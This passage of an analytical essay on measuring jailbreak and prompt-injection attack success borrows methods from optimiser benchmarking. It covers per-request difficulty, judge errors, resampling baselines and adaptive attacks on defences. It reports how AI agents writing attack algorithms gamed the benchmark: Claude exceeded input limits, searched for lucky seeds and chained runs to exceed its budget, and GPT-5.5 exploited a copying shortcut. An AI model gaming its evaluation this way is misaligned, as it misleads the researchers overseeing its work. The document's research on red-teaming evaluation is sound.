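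If each attack had the same success probability p on every request, this reversal couldn't happen. The attack that is better on one attempt would stay better, because 1 − (1 − p)^N increases with p for every N. The fitted distributions explain the reversal. The average success probability per attempt is about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random changes, but α is only 0.16 for ADV-LLM, compared with 0.37 for random changes. ADV-LLM does very well on some requests and almost never succeeds on others. Random changes seldom work on any one attempt, but there are fewer requests on which they almost never succeed.

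Reversals between Best-of-N and TAP in the Fair-ASR results may partly have the same cause. But they are harder to interpret because TAP adapts to the target model's responses, so its chance of success can change from call to call even on a single request.

### Is the Beta distribution right?

The Beta model passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of SABER's 12 combinations. In the other three, Feng and colleagues found borderline results or too many requests with success rates close to 0 or 1.

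*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the Beta distribution has the wrong shape near zero. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution. The unbroken share then falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate, rather than with a fixed exponent like α.

To compare the two, he fitted both to results from up to 100 attempts per request, then predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The tests used 400 harmful requests and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta predictions were off by about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. On the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Most of his experiments added random noise to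 the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do. He found the same general pattern when he changed the text instead.

The disagreement matters for ART because the average of 1/p is finite under Biroli's distribution, so ART would approach a stable value as more requests are added. It could still be a poor summary. His fitted values for the 7-billion-parameter model imply that the median request needs about 81 attempts per success, while the average over requests is about 380. A limit of 100 calls would be far too low to estimate that average.

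Some requests may also be impossible to break with a given attack, and neither distribution allows for this. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the requests has p = 0, so the success rate can never exceed 1 − π. The Decoder's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are compatible with this extension. If 37% of the test scenarios were unbreakable and each of the others had a 7.5% chance of being broken per attempt, the rates would be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, within one percentage point of the reported ones. Three points are too few to show that this is the right explanation. If it were, ART would grow almost in proportion to the call limit, because every unbreakable scenario would use all the calls allowed.

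Judge errors make unbreakable requests hard to identify. If a judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of harmless responses, a request that never really succeeds would still have a 99% chance of at least one recorded success in 1,000 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent unmodified requests 100 times each and measured a success rate of 100% with a check for refusal phrases, but 50% with the stricter judge.

### Difficulty depends on the target model

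COCO separates its functions, which roughly groups them by difficulty. Harmful requests can't be sorted into groups that hold for every comparison, because their difficulty depends on the attack and the target model. ADV-LLM's α on the same 159 requests, with the same judge, is 0.16 against GPT-4.1-mini and 1.44 against Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers had trained it on a close relative of the Llama model, which probably explains why it found so few hard requests there.

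Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories on three Anthropic models, using TAP and a method that rewords each request once without feedback. For both methods together, success rates were 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1.

The models' weak points barely overlapped. Opus 4.8 was vulnerable to requests about developing software exploits, where attacks on both Fable models had success rates near zero. Fable 5 resisted attacks best overall but did worst of the three on misinformation. Against Fable 5.1, the rewording method succeeded on 7.6% of all requests but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. Franco used the same attacker model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but a newer one against Fable 5.1, so part of Fable 5.1's pattern of weaknesses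 may come from the attacker.

Groups of equally hard requests would therefore need recalibrating for every target model, and probably for every attack. The pooled success rates also depend on the mix of requests. Franco's 55 subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests each, and weighting them equally would change those rates without any change in the models. Feng and colleagues similarly treat α and β as properties of a particular set of requests under a particular attack, target model and judge.

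### Independent attempts only

SABER's formula requires each attempt on a request to be an independent draw with the same p. This suits random variation, where each prompt is generated without using the results of earlier ones. It doesn't suit PAIR or TAP, which use earlier responses to write the next prompt. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used a similar Beta model before SABER in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, and they explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreak methods for this reason. Biroli excludes them too. The assumption also fails if the attempts change the target model or its defence.

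Even repeated sampling can break the assumption. If an attacker draws ten responses to each altered prompt, all ten depend on how good that alteration is, so they are worth less than ten attempts that each use a new alteration.

The formula could still apply to an adaptive method if researchers counted each whole run as one attempt. Ten runs of PAIR, each with 20 calls, are ten independent attempts on a request as long as nothing carries over between them. N would then be the number of runs, and p the chance that a run succeeds. These runs are close to COCO's restarts, but the result would not measure how quickly PAIR improves within a run.

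### Which COCO summaries survive pooling

The anytime profile is still valid when harmful requests differ in difficulty. Hansen and colleagues explain that this kind of curve can combine runtimes from any set of problems because each runtime remains a separate data point. The curve shows what share of requests the attack has broken within each budget, but not the chance of breaking a particular request. The 73.6% in the worked example is an average over some requests that are almost certain to break within 100 attempts and others that are almost certain not to.

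Raising the call limit doesn't change the median runtime either, provided that the attack breaks at least half of the requests within the original limit. In the worked example, the median is 18 calls whether the limit is 100 or 1,000. The same is true of other points on the curve once the attack has reached them. Feng and colleagues propose reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%, which would be about 1,170 in the example. This is fixed-target measurement applied to the whole set of requests, so raising the limit can't change the number once the attack has reached the target.

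COCO would simulate a restart by following a failed run on one request with a randomly drawn run, which might be on a much easier request. This is valid only when both runs concern the same request, or requests known to be about equally hard. In the worked example, each run of 100 calls seems to have a 73.6% chance of success, so restarting after every 100 calls appears to break 93% of the requests within 200 calls, but the true figure is 80%.

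Pooled ART, as a count of calls per success, can be used to compare attacks on the same requests with the same limit. To estimate how long an attack takes to succeed, ART needs to be calculated separately for each request, where it equals 1/p and doesn't depend on the limit. Separate results for each category are a compromise that is useful to someone who cares about one kind of harm, but the requests within a category may still be very unequal.

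Measuring every request separately takes many more attempts. Feng and colleagues' full data required 1.59 million attempts for each pair of attack and target model. Estimating only the spread of difficulty is much easier and calls for a different design. With about 800 attempts in total, SABER predicted best with 10 attempts on each of 80 requests. Its average error was 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for 20 attempts on 40 requests and 3.4 for 5 attempts on 159. But ten attempts give little information about any one hard request, because if p is 1%, all ten will fail 90% of the time.

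Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving more attempts to the harder requests. Their procedure always picks a request with the fewest successes so far and, among those, one with the fewest attempts. On simulated data with a few very hard problems among many easy ones, it gave much better predictions than splitting attempts evenly. But it assumes that every request can be broken. If some cannot, then once every other request has broken once, the procedure will spend all its remaining attempts on them, so it would need a limit per request too.

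## Random strings as test instances

Random strings of tokens have no meaning for an attack to exploit, and researchers can draw any number of them from a single distribution. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) compares attack methods using such strings in place of harmful requests. Its design is closer to a COCO suite than those of the other studies discussed here, although its attacks need full access to the target model's weights.

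They wanted to know whether AI agents could write better attack algorithms than the published ones. An agent such as Claude Opus 4.6 read the existing methods and their scores, wrote a new method, tested it, and repeated the process.

### Making a model produce ten random tokens

Each instance is a string of 10 tokens drawn at random from the target model's vocabulary. The attack method has to find an input of 15 tokens that makes the model produce this string. Its score is the *loss*,

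loss = −(1/10) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₀],

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the string, p₂ the probability of the second token once the first is in place, and so on. A loss of zero means that the model is certain to produce the string. (The printed formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens, but the published values look like averages. A model that guessed evenly among 150,000 tokens would score about 12 on average and 120 in total, and the weakest methods score between 10 and 20.)

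Every method gets 10¹⁷ FLOPs per string. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is enough to run the model on these 25 tokens and compute a gradient roughly 100,000 times. A method that uses no gradients can run the model about three times as often.

A jailbreak method may succeed because its designers know something about language, such as how compliant answers usually begin. This knowledge doesn't help with a random string, just as a bias towards the centre of the search space doesn't help an optimiser once COCO has shifted the optimum. The test also avoids the mismatch between an attacker's judge and a benchmark's judge, because the attack uses the same loss as the benchmark's scoring.

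Because random strings have no meaning, the test misses any advantage a method gets from meaning. Panfilov and colleagues tested 33 existing methods, nine of which had parts designed for jailbreaking, and removed most of those parts. Their version of Best-of-N kept a random change only if it lowered the loss. It finished near the bottom, with an average loss of 15.7, although Best-of-N beat nearly all the model-driven methods in Fair-ASR. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a method with a poor rank here isn't necessarily weak.

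### Existing methods against agent-written ones

Panfilov and colleagues ran the 33 methods with their usual settings, then tuned 25 of them with Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings. Each tuned method got 100 trials, all on Qwen-2.5-7B. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had 100 experiments in total, spread over Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. It could see its scores on only five strings. The final comparison used new strings and added two models that the agent had never worked on, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

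The table gives the average loss on the new strings. The columns for existing methods show the best-performing method for each model, while the last column shows a single agent-written method, v82, for all models.

| Target model | Best existing method, usual settings | Best existing method, tuned | Agent's v82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
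| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

v82 has an average loss of 1.85 over the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best single tuned method. But it does clearly worse than existing methods on two of the models. One is Llama-2-7B, which the agent had worked on for 44 of its 100 experiments. The other is Gemma-2-2B, where v82 does worse than ADC, an older method the agent had used as a starting point.

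Picking the best existing method separately for each model favors those methods, because nobody would know in advance which one to pick. The five-model average is biased against them, because Optuna tuned on one model while the agent worked on three. I think v82 is the better method on average, but "state of the art" is too strong for the two models where it lost.

### Overfitting to five strings

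As Optuna tried more settings, the best loss on the visible strings kept falling while the loss on the held-out strings stalled. We would expect this when choosing the best of many noisy scores. Suppose that 100 settings are equally good, with a true average loss of 2.5, and that the random choice of strings gives each five-string average a standard deviation of about 0.3. The best of the 100 will then score about 1.75 on those strings and about 2.5 on new ones.

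The actual figures for Qwen-2.5-7B are similar. I-GCG-LSGM, the strongest existing method on average, is a refinement of GCG.

| Method | Loss on visible strings | Loss on held-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM, usual settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| I-GCG-LSGM, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best by Claude Opus 4.6 (v82) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
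| Best by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Tuning reduced the loss on held-out strings from 4.02 to 2.45, a smaller improvement than the visible strings suggested. The agents' gains also shrank on held-out strings. GLM-5.1's method looks twice as good as untuned I-GCG-LSGM on the visible strings but is only slightly better on the held-out ones.

Some settings were also overfitted to the model they were tuned on. Tuning cut ADC's held-out loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. Of the 12 tuned methods that Panfilov and colleagues ran on all five models, three had a higher average loss with the tuned settings than with their usual ones.

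The visible score can even rank methods in the wrong order. In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues had Claude develop attacks on a content filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, using a single harmful request. On that request, the existing method TAO reached a lower loss (0.01) than Claude's best method (0.13). On 40 new requests, however, Claude's method succeeded 80% of the time and TAO 30%.

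In another run of this experiment, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to break the rules. It used inputs longer than the limit, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the previous run's result, which let it exceed the budget. The visible loss fell to 0.028, but results on held-out requests didn't improve. COCO would count every evaluation since the first run, so restarting from an earlier result wouldn't lower the count.

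### What held-out instances don't catch

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The input is longer than the random string, so a method can include the string in its starting input. The method that did this had the lowest held-out loss, 0.04, although it was no better at searching. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left the method out of their main comparison.

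Testing on new strings couldn't expose the shortcut, because it works on every string. Requiring the input to be shorter than the string would rule out the shortcut, but then most instances would have no solution. For example, with a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V⁹ inputs of nine tokens and V¹⁰ strings of ten, so if each input produces one output, at most 1/V of the strings can be produced.

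Researchers who use language models to write optimisers have the same two problems. To avoid overfitting to particular instances, *LLaMEA-BO* (2025) generates optimisers on instances 1 to 3 of COCO's functions and tests them on instances 4 to 6. But a new instance is still a version of the same public function. *Automatic Design of Optimization Test Problems with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language models may have memorised the functions' source code, and adds 24 functions made by blending pairs of COCO's functions. In *BLADE*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) also use blended functions, with 20 instances for design and 50 for testing. They note that models trained on data from COCO's functions do poorly on other test suites.

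Red-teaming benchmarks are easier to overfit than random strings because their requests are fixed and public. A team that tries 50 versions of an attack on the same 100 requests and publishes the best one does what Optuna did, and the next team starts from the published version. Splitting the requests protects a single paper from accidental overfitting. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), for example, fits its method on 80 HarmBench requests and tests it on 320 others. But those 320 requests are also public, so later designers can have the same head start that ReCode's designers had.

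Fresh random strings take no work to produce, whereas someone has to write fresh harmful requests. A benchmark could therefore keep some requests private and use them only on finished methods. Hansen and colleagues likewise recommend COCO for validating a finished design. For the design phase, they suggest quick informal tests and fewer functions, chosen for the question at hand.

### A loss ten times lower

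Panfilov and colleagues report that v82 reached a loss ten times lower than the best tuned method on the visible strings (0.116 against 1.41). This is a fixed-budget result, so COCO's objection fully applies. For a string with exactly these losses, v82 makes a typical token 3.6 times as probable as the tuned method does, and the whole string about 400,000 times as probable. All three ratios describe the same result, and none of them shows how much faster v82 is, because it might have passed 1.41 after half of the budget or a hundredth of it.

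Fixed-target data would settle this. The natural target is exact reproduction, where the model produces all ten tokens when it always picks the most probable next token. Researchers could add easier targets, such as a series of loss levels, and record how many FLOPs each method needs to reach each one. The result would be an anytime profile with computation on the horizontal axis. Simulated restarts would also be easier to defend than with harmful requests, because all the strings come from one distribution. The strings may still differ in difficulty, as the losses of many methods on Gemma-7B have a standard deviation of 2 or more.

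Exact reproduction is a better final target than a low loss because a single bad token can spoil the output. An average loss of 0.25 over ten tokens could mean that nine are certain and the tenth has a probability of 8%. Shilov, Yang and colleagues saw something like this in *Heads of Security* (2026), when they used the same kind of agent loop against a new defence. The version with the lowest loss (0.245) succeeded on none of six test cases, while one with a loss of 0.344 succeeded on three.

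Their study, by several of the same researchers, also has the fixed-target data that *Claudini* lacks, though it compares defences instead of attack methods. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, an attack adapted to the new defence succeeded on 95% of the examples against an undefended model and 90% against the defended one with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per example, so the defence made little difference at that budget. But the attack needed about 3.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to reach 50% against the defended model, over three times as much as against the undefended one.

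### From random strings to prompt injection

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model print one particular word instead of carrying out the user's instruction. No agent had worked on this model or this task, yet the best methods by Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 instructions. The best tuned existing method succeeded on 41 (82%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003).

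The methods also mostly kept their order. GPT-5.5's best method without the shortcut came between the two, at 92%, and its copying method fell behind the tuned existing ones. Changing the task therefore revealed a weakness that testing on held-out strings had not.

This is good evidence that skill at forcing random strings carries over to a different, hardened model. The new task is still quite close to the old one, though, because in both the attack has the model's weights, tries to force a fixed output, and uses the loss to track progress. The attack also had ten times the budget on the new task. Panfilov and colleagues fed the tokens directly to the model, so some of the successful inputs might not work if typed as ordinary text.

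A black-box attacker can't see the model's loss, so the results don't show which methods would work best against a commercial chatbot. The tests also don't involve a judge of harmfulness, because a program can check whether the model printed the word. The target model stays the same throughout, so the results don't show how well the methods would work against a target that changes in response to attacks.

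Shilov and colleagues provide a harder test of transfer. They applied Kimi's method unchanged to GPT-OSS-20B in two benchmarks where the model acts as an agent with tools. The input had to work as text, and the agent had to take the action the attacker wanted. Against the undefended model, the method succeeded on 55% of the examples in AgentDojo and 31% in InjecAgent. The AgentDojo examples were harder than average because they had kept only those on which a standard fixed attack failed. The InjecAgent figure is low mainly because of the method, since the adapted version reached 95% on the same examples with the same budget.

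## When two success rates measure different things

A program can check whether a model has produced ten given tokens, but deciding whether a response to a harmful request counts as a success is harder. Papers also differ in how many responses they let an attack collect before checking for a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates.

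They require that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and that each rate measure its quantity accurately, which they call *measurement validity*. In their medical analogy, comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one doesn't show which treatment is better, however many patients take part. The same mistake is harder to notice in a red-teaming paper because both numbers are called "attack success rate".

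### The best of 392 responses against a single one

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings the target model uses to choose tokens, such as temperature. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG.

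Generation Exploitation sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separately trained judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG improved its string over 500 steps, and then the target model generated one response for the judge. Generation Exploitation's 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% is the chance that a single response does. By the formula for repeated attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

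Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring responses to 392 of the 500 strings that GCG builds as it runs. This would give both methods the same number of chances but not the same amount of computation, because GCG also tests hundreds of candidate strings at every step.

COCO is less prone to this problem because it counts every attempt. Hansen and colleagues note that independent restarts raise an optimiser's success rate but generally don't change its assessed performance, because the extra successes come at longer runtimes. On an anytime profile, the 89% would appear at 392 target calls, and a reader could also see the same attack's success rate after one call.

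Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the experiment to find out where the gain came from, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on one attempt but gave others a small chance where they'd had practically none, so the average barely changed. Over 49 attempts, a small chance becomes a large one. The pattern was less clean on Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-response rate also rose with temperature.

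### Resampling the unmodified request

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much sampling alone could raise the success rate. They used a large study in which Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, which sent the request unmodified, had only one. Llama 2 7B Chat was among the safest models in that study, with a baseline success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at temperature 2.0, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others below 60%.

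The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Temperature 2.0 is also twice the highest value Huang and colleagues tried, and text sampled at such temperatures is often incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are harmful answers that the model usually suppresses or incoherent ones that the judge wrongly accepts. The baseline is useful in either case, because a method that can't beat it with the same judge and number of calls hasn't shown that its prompts achieve anything.

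Researchers don't need a new experiment for each budget. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula for computing the whole curve from one stored set of responses. If k of M stored responses to a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With 2 successes among 100 responses, the chance is 19% for N = 10 and 75% for N = 50. Averaging over requests gives the baseline's success rate at every budget up to M. The result describes a real attacker's chances only if the stored responses are separate attempts, which they aren't if the target model always answers the same prompt in the same way.

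### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

A baseline success rate of 31% from one unmodified attempt is suspiciously high for a model that often refuses. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Some categories had baseline success rates of 80% to 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could answer without breaking any policy, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something, and Llama 3 answered some of these with requests for more details. Yet Chu and colleagues had concluded from this category that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were highly vulnerable despite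 an explicit ban.

In COCO, a harmless request would be a problem whose target value the optimiser reaches on its first evaluation. It adds the same amount to every method's curve, so the methods look more alike than they are. If 30% of the requests are harmless, a method that succeeds on half of the harmful ones scores 65%. The methods may still rank in the same order, but the 65% is useless as an estimate of how safe the model is.

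Comparisons between categories have a related weakness because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests. A model may look weak on adult content and strong on hate speech only because the adult-content requests were easier to comply with. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept such a comparison if the requests in each category were a fair sample of what real users ask.

### Two equally safe systems, measured at 46% and 60%

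On COCO's main suite, the function value is exact, so there is no doubt about whether an optimiser has reached a target value. A judge can reject a real success or accept a failure. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. For one response per request, the expected result is

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

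Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet it measures the first system at 46% and the second at 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge is stricter with the first system, but its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this.

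Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, a study of one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They also offer an explanation for HarmBench's finding that measured success falls as the target model writes more. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so the judge's error rate probably changes with length.

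If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for one system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for the other. The error rates must come from a sample of responses that people have labelled. The correction becomes unstable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because it then divides by a number near zero.

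Researchers disagree about whether judges are good enough for this. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, was right 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time on the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it accepted were real successes, which means about 30 of the 85 were false. Failures outnumbered successes in this set by more than three to one, so even a moderate false-positive rate produced many false successes.

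*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It found that judges did only slightly better than chance on 6,642 human-labelled responses from five attacks on four models. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already accepted. This leaves out the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right, so the result doesn't describe a judge's accuracy over a whole attack. It does suggest that a second judge adds little information about responses the first has accepted. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and target model. On responses to unmodified requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

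### False successes accumulate with the budget

Each call is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies to them too, with the FPR in place of p. The table gives the chance of at least one false success.

| Harmless responses | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 32.8% |
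| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack that never works will appear to break 63% of the requests within 100 calls. Its anytime profile rises smoothly, and its average runtime (ART) is 100 calls per success. A real attack with a 1% chance of success per call would produce the same profile, so the two cannot be told apart by the shape of the profile.

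The last column is probably too pessimistic for most attacks. Mu measured the 3.9% on a set without refusals, and a judge seldom mistakes a flat refusal for a success. Mistakes may also cluster on certain requests, which would make the false curve rise more slowly. If a tenth of the requests had a false-positive rate of 10% each and the rest had none, the average would be 1% and the false curve would level off at 10%.

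Missed successes matter less as the budget grows, because the judge has several chances to detect an attack that works repeatedly. At large budgets, the judge's errors therefore mostly inflate the success rate.

Judge errors distort success rates most on the hardest requests. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 1% of failures. If an attack really succeeds on 10% of its calls, about 91% of its recorded successes are real. If it succeeds on 0.1%, only about 8% are. Biroli found this pattern on his 20 hardest requests, where nearly all the recorded successes were false and the judge wrongly accepted about 1.4% of the responses. He also rescored 12 million responses from one model. The success rate per response was 4.4% with his original judge, 0.3% with HarmBench's classifier, and 0.12% when both had to agree that a response was a success.

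These errors could undermine the strong results for Best-of-N. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of the attacks on a small Gemma model, but the lowest after correction. The correction multiplied each success rate by the share of accepted responses that were actually harmful. This lowers the rate too much if a run has several accepted responses, because the run succeeds if even one of them is harmful. If each has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five is.

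*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) used a correction of this kind and found that repeated sampling was still highly effective. Repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives than the single-response baseline, because most runs contained several harmful responses. The two results are compatible because one accepted response among thousands is weak evidence of a jailbreak, and several are much better evidence. Fair-ASR stops each run at the first accepted response, so Best-of-N's 81.3% on HarmBench depends on a single verdict per request.

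### Random noise and exploitable errors

COCO also has a suite of 30 noisy functions, which can return a different value each time an optimiser tries the same point. *Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking 2009* (Hansen, Finck and colleagues, 2009) defines three kinds of noise. One multiplies the value by a random factor, another gets worse near the optimum, and the third leaves most values unchanged but occasionally produces an extreme outlier. In all three, a better point has better values at every percentile, so the noise doesn't change which point is really better. Under the first two kinds, an optimiser can recover the order by averaging, because evaluating a point n times reduces the standard error of its average by a factor of √n (Halim, Singh and Ray, 2026, *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*). Under the third, the outliers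 are so extreme that averages never converge, but the median of repeated evaluations still gives the right order.

Some judge errors are random in the same way. A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same response, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking it several times and accepting only a unanimous verdict. If a harmless response has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing three times in a row is 1 in 1,000.

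Repetition doesn't help if the judge consistently mistakes a confident but useless answer for a harmful one. An attack that learns from its judge can make this worse, because prompts that trigger the mistake score well and the attack keeps refining them. The error is then part of the function the attack is optimising. *A Coin Flip for Safety* separates attacks that use the judge's score to guide the search from Best-of-N, which collects false positives by drawing many responses, but none of these attacks is designed to fool the judge.

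Using more judges removes errors peculiar to one judge. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast scorer guided the search, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five other judges, each from a different company, agreed. An earlier panel of three was less useful because one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it was given. Judges also share weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges nearly all agreed with each other but disagreed with the human labels.

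An optimiser can't reach the final target value on COCO's noisy functions, 10⁻⁸ above the optimum, through a lucky draw. Red-teaming lacks this safeguard. If the true value is within 10⁻⁸ of the optimum, the function returns it without noise. Otherwise, Hansen and colleagues add 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ to the noisy value. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak is to have a person check the response after the search has found it.

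### Checking the successes by hand

Each request has at most one first success, so checking them all is practical however many calls are allowed. An experiment with 200 requests and 100 calls each can produce 20,000 responses, but at most 200 first successes. If a first success is false, the researchers should continue the run from that point. If they can't, they know only that the runtime is longer than the number of calls made so far, which is how COCO treats any failed run. Counting the run as a failure after all 100 calls would be unfair to the method, because it might have succeeded in the remaining calls.

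The people checking the responses also need a definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A company worried about real damage might count only responses whose instructions work, and would get a lower success rate from the same set.

Checking first successes doesn't find the real successes that a judge has rejected. Finding those requires a labelled sample of rejected responses. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and jailbreak method, which takes a lot of labelling. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a sample of 100 harmless responses will contain no errors 37% of the time, even though that rate is high enough to ruin a measurement at 100 calls. Separate error rates are therefore most practical for small call budgets,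 while human checks of first successes are a better use of labelling effort for large ones.

The resampling baseline helps at any budget if the same judge scores both it and the attack. False successes raise both curves, so they distort the gap between them less than they distort either curve. The false successes don't cancel exactly, because an attack can change the kind of response the judge scores. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks using strings of nonsense produce more rambling, made-up answers, which judges are more likely to mistake for successes.

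## Attacks rebuilt for each defence

A success rate describes only the attack that the researchers ran, even when people check every success by hand. That is enough for COCO, because its results are meant to describe only a finished algorithm, run with the same settings on every function. But someone evaluating a defence also needs to know about attacks that nobody has written yet, because a real attacker can study the defence and write one.

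Nasr and colleagues therefore chose and adapted attacks to suit each defence. In October 2025, they reported results for 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, and three train the model on known attacks. Four put a separate detector around the model, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

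For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work:

- A gradient-based attack faced only one defence.
- A reinforcement-learning attack faced four. It makes 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case and updates the attacker model's own weights according to the scores.
- A search attack faced the other eight, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes eight candidates at a time after seeing earlier attempts, the target model's responses and a critic model's scores.
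- More than 500 people attacked defended models in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

No attack was tested against all 12 defences, and the benchmarks differed too. Nasr and colleagues warn that the success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

The best-known results are for two prompting defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attack that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The table gives both rates for several defences and target models, with the fixed attack first.

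| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 100% | 35%, 100% | 5%, 96% | 0%, 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 28%, 99% | 1%, 99% | 0%, 47% |
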